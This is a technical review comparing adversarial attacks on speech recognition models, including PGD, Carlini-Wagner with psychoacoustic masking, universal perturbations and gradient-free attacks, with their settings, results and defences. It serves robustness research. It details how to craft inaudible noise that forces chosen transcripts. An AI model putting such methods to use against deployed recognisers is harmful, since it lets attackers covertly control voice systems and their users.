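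Fu and colleagues' smoothed model classified 67% of images correctly under FGSM and about 75% under PGD with 20 steps. An attack that restarted its search from 20 calculated starting points cut its accuracy to 0.15%. Ordinary PGD noise also worked when they computed it on a model without smoothing. The smoothed model classified only 8% of images correctly with that noise added. Harmful noise therefore existed within the limit, but the smoothed model's own gradients did not lead to it. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), a later study of image classifiers, similarly traces inflated robustness to label smoothing combined with one-step adversarial training.

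Goibert's *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) reported that label smoothing generally made image models more robust to several attacks, including Carlini-Wagner. Such results depend heavily on the details of the attack. Fu and colleagues found that the original Carlini-Wagner attack left their smoothed model 8% accurate when the search began from a black image, but 38% accurate when it began from the image under attack.

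The explanation from image models only partly fits Espresso. Smoothing also protected the image models from FGSM, but it made Espresso much more vulnerable to FGSM at a limit of 0.01. Fu and colleagues saw strong protection from PGD only with s above 0.3, and Żelasko and colleagues do not state the value of s they used.

Two features of the speech experiment may have contributed to the reversal. Both attacks lowered the loss on a random phrase but were scored by WER against the correct transcript, so PGD could have come closer to its phrase while disturbing the transcript less. FGSM also adds more noise energy at the same perturbation limit, because it changes every sample by the full amount allowed. If the gradient signs had changed at random over the seven steps, PGD noise would have been about 5.5 dB fainter. Żelasko and colleagues do not report the loss or the noise energy, which would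 help separate these effects. Neither feature alone explains why retraining without smoothing restored the normal order, since the attacks and score were the same both times.

The normal order does not prove that the gradients are sound, either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that showed none of the five usual signs of masking but still failed against an attack with better gradient estimates. The error rates of 58.6% for Espresso without smoothing and 97.5% for DeepSpeech 2 are therefore lower bounds on the error rates an attacker could cause at that limit.

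### A targeted attack with unequal limits

Żelasko and colleagues also ran a stronger targeted attack. It first searches for noise that produces the target sentence, lowering the noise limit as it goes, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. It then uses a model of hearing to make the noise less audible. On 100 recordings, each paired with a target of matching length, the attack reached a target WER of 5.1% on DeepSpeech 2 and 4.0% on Espresso. Espresso's target WER was 5.8% without label smoothing, so smoothing gave no protection against this attack.

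The attacks that make the two models look equally vulnerable had very different noise limits. The search started with a limit of 0.01 for DeepSpeech 2 and 0.75 for Espresso, a difference of 37.5 dB. On a scale from −1 to 1, a change of 0.75 can be larger than the speech. Żelasko and colleagues chose separate settings to get a low target WER on both models before they added defences. These settings suit a test of defences, but they do not show how much noise each model can withstand.

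The noise on Espresso may have ended up much fainter than the starting limit of 0.75, since the attack repeatedly halved that limit and seven halvings would have brought it below 0.01. The paper does not report the final noise levels. But Żelasko and colleagues mention the high magnitude of the noise they computed on Espresso when they discuss whether it also works on the other model. This suggests that Espresso did need more noise. If so, it was harder to attack, even though the scores were equal.

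The same problem affects their test of randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to a recording before the model transcribes it. The random noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. Żelasko and colleagues also tried training the models on noisy speech:

| Target WER | DeepSpeech 2 | Espresso |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Random noise added before transcription | 80.1% | 24.7% |
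| Model trained on noisy speech | 82.6% | 12.6% |
| Both | 86.7% | 26.4% |

The attacker's sentences survived the random noise much better on Espresso than on DeepSpeech 2. A weakness of the Transformer could explain this, but so could louder adversarial noise. On DeepSpeech 2, the peak limit of 0.01 meant that the adversarial noise could not have more energy on average than the random noise. On Espresso, it could be many times louder than the random noise and so harder to drown out.

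Olivier and Raj showed that targeted attacks on DeepSpeech 2 can also withstand random noise if the adversarial perturbation is louder. They criticised the earlier evaluation as incomplete because its attacks did not adapt to the defence. Their own Carlini-Wagner attack averaged the gradient over 16 passes with different random noise. Without a defence, it produced the target sentences on DeepSpeech 2 at an SNR of 27 dB. Against defences that added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and combined several transcripts, it still reached a target WER of 4% to 8%, but the SNR fell to between 10 and 14 dB.

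The most effective defence in the 2021 comparison was a vocoder, a network that rebuilds the waveform from a compressed description of the sound and loses some of the adversarial noise. It raised target WER to about 100% on both models. Combined with training on noisy speech, it also reduced true WER under the targeted attack to 37.2% for DeepSpeech 2 and 15.8% for Espresso. In those tests the attacker did not know about the vocoder. When Żelasko and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech 2 and its vocoder together, true WER rose to 97.6%, although target WER was still 93.0%. They did not try this on Espresso because it required too much computation, so the 15.8% applies only to an attacker who cannot compute gradients through the vocoder.

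## Attacking attention decoders: Lingvo in 2019 and a two-output model in 2022

DeepSpeech 2 and Espresso differ in too many ways to show whether an attention decoder is harder to attack than a CTC output. Two other studies are more informative. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made an LSTM model with an attention decoder output all 1,000 target sentences they tried. Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, attached both kinds of output to the same type of encoder and found it much harder to make the attention decoder produce a chosen sentence.

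### Teacher forcing

The CTC loss adds up all the alignments of the target sentence after one pass through the network. An attention decoder has no alignments to add up. Its loss is a sum over the tokens of the target, and each token's probability depends on the audio and on the tokens before it:

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(t_i \mid x+\delta,\ t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Developers usually compute this loss with teacher forcing, which means they feed the decoder the correct earlier tokens instead of its own predictions. An attacker who reuses the training loss likewise feeds it the target's earlier tokens. But when the model transcribes a recording, the only earlier tokens the decoder has are its own.

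The loss can therefore be a poor guide to whether an attack is about to succeed. Suppose the target is "open the door", with one token per word. With one noise, the model gives "open" a probability of 0.45 and its rival "often" 0.50. Given the correct preceding words, it gives "the" and "door" 0.99 each. The loss is 0.82, but greedy decoding starts with "often", and the loss doesn't measure what the model outputs after that. With another noise, the model gives all three target tokens 0.60. The loss is higher, at 1.53, yet greedy decoding outputs the target exactly.

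An attack that uses teacher forcing can still succeed. If every target token is the most probable one given the target tokens before it, greedy decoding outputs the target, because the model's own history is then the same as the supplied one. A partly successful attack can still score well on target WER against a CTC model, because a wrong symbol at one frame doesn't change the probabilities at other frames, whereas in an attention decoder one wrong token can make later tokens wrong too.

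The first token is a special case because the loss supplies no target words before it. In their Whisper study, Olivier and Raj found that the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack did not work well on the model and that the first token was particularly hard to push towards the target, so they gave that token extra weight.

Researchers disagree about how far an early error spreads. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned that early mistakes can grow quickly because they lead the model into states that did not occur in training. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias (*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). As a partial remedy, the decoder in *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) received a character sampled from its own predictions 10% of the time during training. However,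 *Flipped Classroom* (2022), a paper on forecasting, cites work by He and colleagues that found exposure bias less serious in language generation than most people believe.

An attacked decoder can recover from a wrong token or lose track of the rest of the recording. Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, used single-step untargeted attacks on an LSTM model with both CTC and attention outputs. In one test, they raised the loss on only three tokens near the start of a sentence. The transcript changed from "any gave christina a present and it was beautiful" to "any game christian out priasant and it was beautiful", so the decoder recovered after a few words. Loops and dropped passages were rare across a larger test set. *TransferBreaker* (2026), by contrast, describes attacked Whisper models that repeated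 themselves endlessly or produced fluent text unrelated to the recording, while errors in CTC models stayed close to the corrupted sound.

### Every target reached on Lingvo

Qin and colleagues attacked a model from Lingvo, Google's toolkit for sequence models. The model's encoder has convolutional and LSTM layers, and its decoder is an LSTM. They wanted to hide the noise from listeners and to make adversarial examples that would still work after playback in a room.

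The first stage of their attack searches for fairly quiet noise that makes the model output the target sentence. It runs for 1,000 iterations, adjusting the noise to lower the decoder's cross-entropy loss on the target. The noise peak is initially limited to 2,000 on the 16-bit scale, about 6% of the maximum. Every ten iterations, the software transcribes the altered audio. If the transcript matches the target, the limit drops to 80% of the current noise peak, about 2 dB below it.

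This shrinking limit comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the first stage has no energy penalty. The paper's update formula uses the sign of the gradient and clips the result, which makes this stage targeted PGD with a limit that tightens after each success. But the appendix names Adam as the optimiser, so the exact update is uncertain.

The second stage replaces the peak limit with a model of hearing. The model relies on frequency masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. For each short window of the original recording, the software finds the loudest peaks in the spectrum and computes how much sound each one would hide at every other frequency. It combines these values with the quietest sound a person can hear in silence to get a masking threshold θ for each frequency.

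A loud tone masks noise at higher frequencies more than at lower ones. In Qin and colleagues' formulas, an 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz masks noise of up to about 59 dB at 1,165 Hz, but only about 45 dB at 850 Hz. These levels are relative, with the loudest component of the speech set to 96 dB. If no other sound covered it, a 50 dB noise component would be inaudible at 1,165 Hz but audible at 850 Hz.

The attack adds a penalty for noise above the threshold:

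$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\big(\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\ 0\big)$$

Here K is the number of frequencies and p̄ is the level of the noise at frequency k. The 50 dB component adds nothing to the sum at 1,165 Hz and about 5 at 850 Hz. The noise can therefore be louder wherever the speech masks it.

A weight α, initially 0.05, balances this penalty against the loss on the target sentence. The attack raises α by a fifth every 20 iterations if the model outputs the target, and lowers it by a fifth every 50 iterations if the model does not. The stage runs for 4,000 iterations. Qin and colleagues needed the first stage because they found it hard to push loud noise under the threshold while also fooling the model.

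Qin and colleagues took 1,000 recordings from the clean LibriSpeech test set and paired each with another sentence of about the same length from that set. All 1,000 attacks produced the target exactly, whereas the model transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without error. They do not discuss teacher forcing, but they judged success by the transcript the model produced, so the decoder had to generate every target using its own earlier tokens as input.

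The Carlini-Wagner attack also succeeded without the hearing model. For the listening test, they ran it on 100 of the recordings with the same targets, and it succeeded on all of them. An LSTM encoder-decoder can therefore be an easy target for that attack, although Olivier and Raj later reached only a 66% success rate on a different model. The Lingvo paper gives no SNR for either attack, so it is unclear whether the model needed more noise than DeepSpeech did.

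### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, removed three who failed control questions, and gave each participant 20 tasks of one kind. Participants wore headphones and could replay the clips.

| Question | Unaltered audio | Carlini-Wagner noise | Noise shaped by the hearing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of two clips is more natural? (chose the unaltered one) | – | 82% | 66% |
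| Are these two clips identical? (yes, compared with unaltered audio) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

When listeners heard a single clip, they did not judge speech with the shaped noise to be significantly noisier than clean speech. When they heard both versions, they chose the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the noise was faint but not completely inaudible.

The second stage changes how the noise sounds more than its level. Olivier and Raj pointed out in 2021 that this stage does not improve the SNR of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and in their seven-model comparison the two attacks gave almost identical results, with SNRs within 3 dB of each other. The two-stage attack can therefore substitute for Carlini-Wagner in comparisons of architectures. It is also the stronger targeted attack that Żelasko and colleagues used on DeepSpeech 2 and Espresso.

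None of the examples from either attack worked after simulated room echoes were added. To make examples that did, Qin and colleagues computed the loss on audio passed through randomly chosen simulated rooms. In 100 new simulated rooms, the resulting examples succeeded 63% of the time, but every listener heard noise in them. Adding the hearing model lowered success to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise. Qin and colleagues did not achieve the attack through a real loudspeaker.

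### Targeted PGD on two outputs

Das and Chau ran targeted PGD, which most comparisons leave out. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, it tries to make the model output a chosen transcription, but it drops the energy penalty and the shrinking limit on the perturbation. Olivier and Raj remark in the Whisper study that targeted attacks on speech recognisers need optimisation tricks beyond plain PGD. Das and Chau's results show how far plain PGD gets with enough steps.

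Their model has a Conformer encoder with 12 blocks, a CTC output and a Transformer decoder with 6 blocks. They started from a public model that already had both outputs and fine-tuned it on English recordings from Common Voice by speakers with US and Indian accents. The training loss was a weighted sum:

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{CTC}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{decoder}}$$

They trained five versions, with λ set to 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Only the decoder is trained when λ is 0, and only the CTC output when it is 1. A model with both outputs can also combine their scores when it transcribes, with its own weight for each. The attack minimised the loss of whichever outputs the model used for transcription.

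The noise had a limit of 2.0 on its L2 norm, the same norm that SNR uses, and each step had a length of 0.05. If the samples run from −1 to 1, a five-second recording with a typical level of 0.1 has a norm of about 28, so this limit corresponds to an SNR of about 23 dB. Forty steps in one direction would reach it. The attack ran for up to 2,000 steps, compared with seven in the 2021 experiment, and Das and Chau measured target WER on about 1,000 test recordings:

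| Outputs trained | Outputs used to transcribe | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | CTC | 37.53% | 15.19% | 8.99% | 7.14% |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | Both | 61.55% | 37.49% | 26.09% | 20.40% |
| Decoder | Decoder | 93.35% | 72.31% | 57.57% | 49.79% |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | Decoder | 99.95% | 81.29% | 68.45% | 63.29% |
| Both (λ = 0.5) and accent classifier | Decoder | 100.65% | 85.06% | 73.70% | 67.04% |

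After 2,000 steps, the CTC model got about 93% of the attacker's words right, while the decoder model got only about half. Both models have the same type of encoder, so layer type cannot explain the difference.

The model in the last row, which also learned to classify the speaker's accent, has a target WER of 67.04%. Das and Chau report this as a gain in robustness of 17.25 points over the decoder baseline and 59.90 points over the CTC baseline. Most of the larger gain comes from transcribing with a decoder instead of CTC, since a decoder trained alone accounts for 42.65 points. Training the encoder with CTC as well adds 13.50 points, and the accent classifier adds the last 3.75.

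The main pitfall Das and Chau identify is keeping the CTC output for transcription. Combining both outputs is common practice, but here it made the model easier to attack than using the decoder alone. They suggest that because CTC tends to make very confident predictions at isolated frames, an attacker can create high CTC scores that override the decoder. They did not test this, and if the CTC scores simply overrode the decoder, giving them more weight should have helped the attacker. Instead, raising the CTC weight λ from 0.3 to 0.7 for both training and transcription made the attack less successful, with target WER after 2,000 steps rising from 19.22% to 36.99%. Das and Chau think a CTC output with less training is easier to manipulate, but they changed the training and transcription weights together, so their results can't separate the two effects.

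In models trained without CTC, the accent task improved robustness at moderate weights but slightly lowered it when the task made up only 10% of the loss.

The attack on the decoder was still improving at 2,000 steps. The decoder's target WER fell by almost 8 points over the last 500 steps, while the CTC model's fell by less than 2. The gap between them shrank from 57 points at 1,000 steps to 43 at 2,000. Part of the decoder's advantage therefore comes from the attack progressing more slowly against it, and a longer run or a better optimiser might reduce that advantage further. On Lingvo, the search could begin with loud noise and reduce it after reaching the target. For a five-second recording, Qin and colleagues' starting limit allows a norm of about 17, more than eight times Das and Chau's fixed limit.

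The choice of targets may also have helped the decoder resist the attack. Das and Chau used a lorem-ipsum generator, which normally produces pseudo-Latin filler text, to avoid any overlap with the true transcripts. A decoder learns which words tend to follow one another, so it should be harder to make it output such text than ordinary English. Qin and colleagues used sentences from audiobooks as targets.

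### One noise for every recording

An attention decoder can also be easier to attack than a CTC output. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) looked for a single four-second noise that would make a model output the same phrase for any recording. Their attention and CTC models used the same Conformer encoder design. With "thank you" as the target, the noise worked on 98.7% of the clean LibriSpeech test set for the attention model and on none of it for the CTC model.

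Plots of the attention weights explain the difference. The decoder attended only to the noise at the start of the recording, output "thank you", and then produced its end token without using the rest. A CTC model cannot stop early like this because it outputs a symbol for every frame, including the frames of clean speech after the noise.

This weakness applies to short phrases and loud noise. Lu and colleagues did not try to hide the noise, which peaked at about the same level as the speech. When they played a quieter noise before the speech, the target phrase "thank you" still worked almost every time on the attention model, but a ten-word line from Hamlet worked on only about 2% of recordings, and a longer sentence never worked. An attack on a single recording can fit its noise to that recording, so it does not depend on this weakness.

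Lu and colleagues also computed a universal noise for an untargeted attack. It raised true WER on the clean test set to 76.0% for the attention model and 106.1% for the CTC model. The attention model was therefore harder to disrupt, even though it was easier to steer towards a short phrase. The targeted and untargeted attacks both used gradient descent under a peak limit and differed only in their goal.

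## Seven models under both attacks, 2022

Olivier and Raj varied both the encoder and the output, while Das and Chau kept one type of encoder and varied the output. Olivier and Raj used both the Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks. They tested an LSTM and a Transformer, each in one version with an attention decoder and one with CTC output, along with three wav2vec 2.0 models. They released the study as a preprint in March 2022 and published it at the speech conference Interspeech later that year. The reversal between LSTMs and Transformers comes from this study.

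### Models and settings

SpeechBrain's developers had trained both encoder-decoders on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech, and the two CTC models are the encoders from these systems, used alone. When Olivier and Raj tested a decoder, they left the CTC output out of both the attack and the transcription. This matters because adding CTC scores made Das and Chau's decoder easier to attack. Olivier and Raj also used no external language model, so the transcripts depend only on the network under attack.

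These four models contain only two separately trained encoders, so any peculiarity of one encoder affects the LSTM-Transformer comparison both with and without a decoder. Finding the same difference in both comparisons is therefore weaker evidence than two independent results.

The three wav2vec 2.0 models also have Transformer encoders. Two are the smaller "base" version, one fine-tuned on 100 hours of transcribed speech and the other on 960. The third is the large version, fine-tuned on 960 hours. They differ from SpeechBrain's Transformer in their pretraining and their character-level output.

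Olivier and Raj ran four main attacks on all seven models:

| Attack | Goal | Uses gradients | Iterations | Recordings | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Any wrong transcript | Yes | 100 | Whole clean test set | Fixed in advance |
| Carlini-Wagner | A chosen sentence | Yes | 5,000 | 100 | As low as the attack can get it |
| Genetic | Any wrong transcript | No | 2,000 | 100 | Fixed at 20 dB on average |
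| Kenansville | Any wrong transcript | No | – | Whole clean test set | Fixed in advance |

The slow attacks ran on only 100 recordings because they take so much computing time. Even with PGD, one evaluation takes about 30 hours on a single Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, according to the instructions for *robust_speech*, the code package from CMU's MLSP lab that came out of this work.

Olivier and Raj varied the noise level for PGD and Kenansville but kept all other settings of each attack the same for every model. This prevented them from favouring one model by tuning the attack on it more carefully, but a fixed setting may suit one architecture better than another. The Carlini-Wagner attack is sensitive to the constant that weighs the target loss against the noise energy, and Olivier and Raj used different values of this constant for small and large models in their later Whisper study.

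### Carlini-Wagner results

For each recording, Olivier and Raj used whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the true transcript. Long targets are harder to reach, so matching the length keeps the difficulty similar across recordings. Three sentences is still a narrow range, since the 2018 study of DeepSpeech used ten random targets per recording.

| Model | Clean WER | Success rate | Target WER | SNR | Noise amplitude relative to speech |
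|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.02% | 66% | 16.98% | 14 dB | 20% |
| LSTM CTC | 6.15% | 91% | 4.63% | 23 dB | 7% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.11% | 100% | 0% | 37 dB | 1.4% |
| Transformer CTC | 5.88% | 100% | 0% | 40 dB | 1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.27% | 100% | 0% | 35 dB | 1.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.53% | 100% | 0% | 35 dB | 1.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.85% | 100% | 0% | 32 dB | 2.5% |

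The last column follows from the SNR. The two encoder-decoders are 23 dB apart, which is a large difference in amplitude:

$$10^{23/20} \approx 14$$

The noise on the LSTM was about 14 times as strong as the noise on the Transformer, yet it produced the target for only two in three recordings. Its signal-to-noise ratio was 14 dB, below the 20 dB that Olivier and Raj treat as the minimum for noise that does not disturb comprehension. The noise on every Transformer-based model was in or near the range they call imperceptible.

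The gap between the two CTC models was 17 dB, or a factor of 7. Changing the output made less difference. The attacker needed 2.8 times as much noise for the LSTM with its decoder as for the same encoder with CTC output. For the Transformer, the ratio was 1.4.

The difference in success rates is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 recordings, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 56% to 75% for a success rate of 66%, and roughly 84% to 95% for a rate of 91%. For a model on which all 100 attacks succeeded, the interval is about 96% to 100%.

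Olivier and Raj do not state whether the SNR averages include failed attacks. If they do, the failures could lower the averages, because the attack tightens its noise limit only after it has reached the target, and a failed attempt can therefore end with loud noise. But this could not produce the whole gap. If the 66 successful attacks on the LSTM encoder-decoder averaged 37 dB, as on the Transformer, the 34 failures would have to average about −31 dB, which means noise more than 30 times as strong as the speech.

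Many failed attacks came fairly close to the target. A successful attack adds nothing to target WER, so the LSTM encoder-decoder's 16.98% comes entirely from its 34 failures. If those targets were of average length, the model got about half of the attacker's words wrong per failure, on average. The same calculation also gives about half for the nine failures on the LSTM CTC model. Other settings or more steps might have made some of these attacks succeed, so the 66% success rate may understate how vulnerable the LSTM encoder-decoder is. Qin and colleagues' full success on Lingvo, another LSTM encoder-decoder, also suggests this.

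Accuracy on clean speech does not predict these results. The two base wav2vec 2.0 models have clean error rates of 6.27% and 3.53%, but the attack needed the same amount of noise for both. It needed slightly more for the large model, which has the lowest clean error rate, and by far the most for the LSTM encoder-decoder, which ranks in the middle for accuracy.

### PGD results

Olivier and Raj ran untargeted PGD for 100 steps, raising the loss on the true transcript. This search is longer and more direct than the one in the 2021 comparison, which took seven steps towards a random phrase.

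They ran the attack with two kinds of noise limit. One is the peak limit from the earlier experiments, also called an L∞ limit, which cuts back each sample separately. The other is an L2 limit on the norm of the whole noise signal. After each step, if the norm is above the limit ε, the attack scales the entire noise down:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

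If the noise has two samples, 3 and 4, its L2 norm is 5. An L2 limit of 2.5 halves them to 1.5 and 2, which preserves their ratio, while a peak limit of 2.5 reduces both to 2.5, so they become equal.

The L2 limit also depends on the loudness of the recording, because the experimenter fixes the SNR and computes ε for each recording. For five seconds of speech with a typical level of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the noise at 25 dB can have a norm of up to about 1.6. That is 0.0056 per sample if the noise is spread evenly, but the attack could instead put all of it into a tenth of the recording, at about 0.018 per sample, which a peak limit of 0.0056 would rule out.

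Olivier and Raj plotted true WER against SNR for each kind of limit. The curves differ widely between models, but the models rank in almost the same order in both plots. At a given SNR, encoder-decoders had lower error rates than CTC models, and Transformers had lower rates than LSTMs. The table shows this order alongside the Carlini-Wagner results.

| Models compared | Harder to attack with PGD | Harder to attack with Carlini-Wagner |
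|---|---|---|
| LSTM and Transformer, both with a decoder | Transformer | LSTM |
| LSTM and Transformer, both with CTC output | Transformer | LSTM |
| LSTM encoder with a decoder and with CTC output | Decoder | Decoder |
| Transformer encoder with a decoder and with CTC output | Decoder | Decoder |

The order of LSTM and Transformer reverses, but with the same encoder, the decoder is harder to attack than the CTC output in every case. This advantage does not hold across different encoders. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed slightly more noise for the wav2vec 2.0 models (32 to 35 dB), which use CTC output, than for the Transformer encoder-decoder (37 dB).

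Only the Transformer CTC model ranked differently in the two PGD plots. Compared with the other models, it was more robust under the peak limit than under the L2 limit. Its advantage over the LSTM under PGD is therefore less certain than that of the Transformer encoder-decoder. Its ranking may have changed because the noise that harms it most is concentrated in a few parts of the recording, which only an L2 limit permits. Olivier and Raj do not explain the exception, and they did not analyse where in the recordings the noise fell.

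The Transformer is harder to attack with PGD than the LSTM, but it is still vulnerable. In their Whisper study, Olivier and Raj attacked SpeechBrain's Transformer encoder-decoder again with an L2 limit and 200 steps. Its error rate rose from 2.4% to 63.2% at 40 dB and to 75.9% at 35 dB. They also repeated the Carlini-Wagner attack on 17 recordings, using one target sentence instead of three and 2,000 steps instead of 5,000. It again succeeded every time, at the same average SNR of 37 dB as in the seven-model comparison.

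PGD results depend heavily on the attack's settings. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, reference results from a platform for testing attacks and defences, lists a 46% error rate for DeepSpeech 2 under PGD at 20 dB. Olivier and Raj reached 100% on DeepSpeech 2 in 2021 with fainter noise, at 25 dB. Comparing models within one study avoids much of this problem, but the same 100 steps may still bring the search closer to its best result on one model than on another.

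The results can reverse between the two attacks because untargeted PGD tests how hard it is to make a model transcribe speech wrongly, while Carlini-Wagner tests how hard it is to make the model output a chosen phrase. Lu and colleagues' attention model had already proved hard to push into errors but easy to make output a chosen phrase, though only a short one.

### Attacks without gradients

PGD and Carlini-Wagner both use the model's gradients, so they can fail if the gradients are misleading. Olivier and Raj also ran two attacks that do not use gradients.

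The genetic attack keeps a population of candidate noises, scores each one by the loss it causes, forms the next population from the best candidates, and repeats. Earlier researchers had developed it as a targeted attack on Speech Commands, a dataset of single spoken words, where the model chose between ten labels. Making a full recogniser output a chosen English sentence in this way is far harder, so Olivier and Raj instead tried to raise the loss on the true transcript.

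| Model | Clean WER | WER under the genetic attack | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.02% | 25.49% | 20.5 |
| LSTM CTC | 6.15% | 24.27% | 18.1 |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.11% | 21.60% | 17.5 |
| Transformer CTC | 5.88% | 20.63% | 14.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.27% | 13.19% | 6.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.53% | 16.63% | 13.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.85% | 11.08% | 8.2 |

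The genetic attack was weak on every model. On the Transformer encoder-decoder, it caused an error rate of 21.6% at about 20 dB. PGD later caused about three times as many errors on SpeechBrain's Transformer with noise at a tenth of that amplitude. PGD uses a gradient to work out how to change all 80,000 samples of a five-second recording at once, whereas each trial in a genetic search returns only a single score.

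The LSTMs did slightly worse than the Transformers under the genetic attack, as they did under PGD. This suggests that misleading gradients don't fully explain the Transformer's advantage against untargeted attacks. The support is modest, because the two encoder-decoders differ by only 3.9 points on 100 recordings, or about 80 words if the recordings average 20 words each. The genetic attack may also have found few weaknesses specific to each model, in which case its results mostly reflect how well the models tolerate loud noise of any kind.

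The decoders' advantage did not appear here. Both encoder-decoders were more accurate on clean speech than the CTC models that share their encoders, but their error rates here were about one point higher. A difference of one point could easily be chance. Still, if decoders were much more stable than CTC outputs, some of their advantage should have remained when the attacker stopped using gradients.

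The Kenansville attack splits a recording into its frequency components and removes the weakest ones, without using the model. People barely notice the loss, but recognisers tend to rely more than people do on high frequencies, where speech has little energy. The removed components count as the noise in the SNR. Suppose a recording has six components with energies of 100, 40, 5, 3, 1 and 1. Removing one of the two weakest takes away 1/150 of the energy and gives an SNR of about 22 dB. Removing both lowers it to about 19 dB, so an attacker who must keep the SNR at 20 dB or above can remove only one.

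At SNRs above 20 dB, the Kenansville attack did not significantly raise any of the seven models' error rates. Below 20 dB, listeners can easily hear the damage. Armory shows a similar pattern for DeepSpeech 2, whose error rate rose from 10% to 27% at 20 dB but only to 11% at 30 dB. Olivier and Raj point out that the original attack's published examples used lower-quality speech than LibriSpeech's clean test set. They suggest that Kenansville may work best on recordings that a model already finds difficult.

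### Depth and gradient masking

Olivier and Raj tentatively attribute the advantage of decoders to gradient masking, a known effect of great depth. An encoder-decoder is deeper than its encoder alone, and the gradient has to pass back through the decoder before it reaches the encoder and the audio. Masking could make these models look more robust to PGD than they are.

Olivier and Raj see support for this explanation in the Carlini-Wagner result on the Transformer encoder-decoder. They consider that attack's objective especially good at getting around optimisation problems, and the attack reached every target at 37 dB. This was only 3 dB worse for the attacker than the result on the Transformer's CTC output. The slightly higher error rates of encoder-decoders under the genetic attack also fit the explanation, though Olivier and Raj do not make that argument.

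The LSTM results fit less well with the idea that the Carlini-Wagner attack avoids the problems that depth causes. If it did, the decoder should have given the LSTM little protection, but the decoder made the attack need 9 dB more noise and lowered its success rate from 91% to 66%. Either the attack did not avoid those problems on this model, or the LSTM's decoder is harder to steer.

Olivier and Raj do not explain why LSTM and Transformer change places, writing that these results are "harder to explain, and certainly deserve more attention in future works". Their argument about depth concerns the decoder, which is present or absent equally in both types of model, so it does not account for the difference. Encoder depth is not an obvious explanation either, because an LSTM is also deep in time. Its gradients pass through hundreds of frames, so one would expect PGD to be less effective against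 the LSTM than against the Transformer.

Because of this reversal, they recommend testing new attacks on several models and new models with several attacks. A developer choosing the safer of these two encoder-decoders would have picked the Transformer after running only PGD and the LSTM after running only Carlini-Wagner.

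## Two later studies that ran the same attack code, 2024

Two papers from 2024 repeated the Carlini-Wagner attack on models from SpeechBrain, the toolkit that supplied the LSTMs and Transformers used in 2022. In both, the attack again needed far less noise against the Transformer encoder-decoder than against any LSTM. Only one paper also ran PGD. The Transformer did no better under that attack, but the noise was so loud that every model got nearly every word wrong.

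Both 2024 teams used the attack code that Olivier and Raj had released, so neither paper independently checks the 2022 implementation, and an error in it would affect all three studies. The 2024 papers share two authors, Matías Pizarro and Asja Fischer, but have none in common with the 2022 study.

### Carlini-Wagner in four languages

At a machine learning conference in July 2024, Pizarro and colleagues presented *DistriBlock*, a paper on detecting adversarial audio from a model's output probabilities. They tested their detector by attacking seven models. The LSTM and Transformer models are encoder-decoders, and the wav2vec 2.0 models have CTC output.

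The results for each attack are averages over 100 recordings of at most five seconds, a limit that saved computing time. Each recording had its own target sentence from the same corpus, with as many tokens as the true transcript. The last column below gives the peak-based measure, which is higher for fainter noise.

| Model | Corpus | Output tokens | Success rate | Segmental SNR | Speech peak over noise peak |
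|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, English | LibriSpeech | 1,000 | 98% | 14.9 dB | 33.3 dB |
| LSTM, English, with language model | LibriSpeech | 5,000 | 98% | 17.5 dB | 36.5 dB |
| Transformer, English, with language model | LibriSpeech | 5,000 | 100% | 27.9 dB | 53.5 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | Aishell | 21,128 | 99% | 22.2 dB | 31.4 dB |
| Transformer, Mandarin | Aishell | 5,000 | 100% | 31.9 dB | 49.4 dB |
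| LSTM, Italian | Common Voice | 500 | 97% | 17.8 dB | 44.5 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | Common Voice | 32 | 100% | 20.6 dB | 50.9 dB |

Segmental SNR depends strongly on the corpus, so only models tested on the same recordings are comparable. On LibriSpeech, the Transformer's segmental SNR is 13 dB higher than the first LSTM's. The second LSTM is a closer match to the Transformer because both have the same number of output tokens and use a language model. The gap between these two is about 10 dB, so the noise on the LSTM had roughly three times the amplitude. By the peak-based measure, the gap is 17 dB, or a factor of seven.

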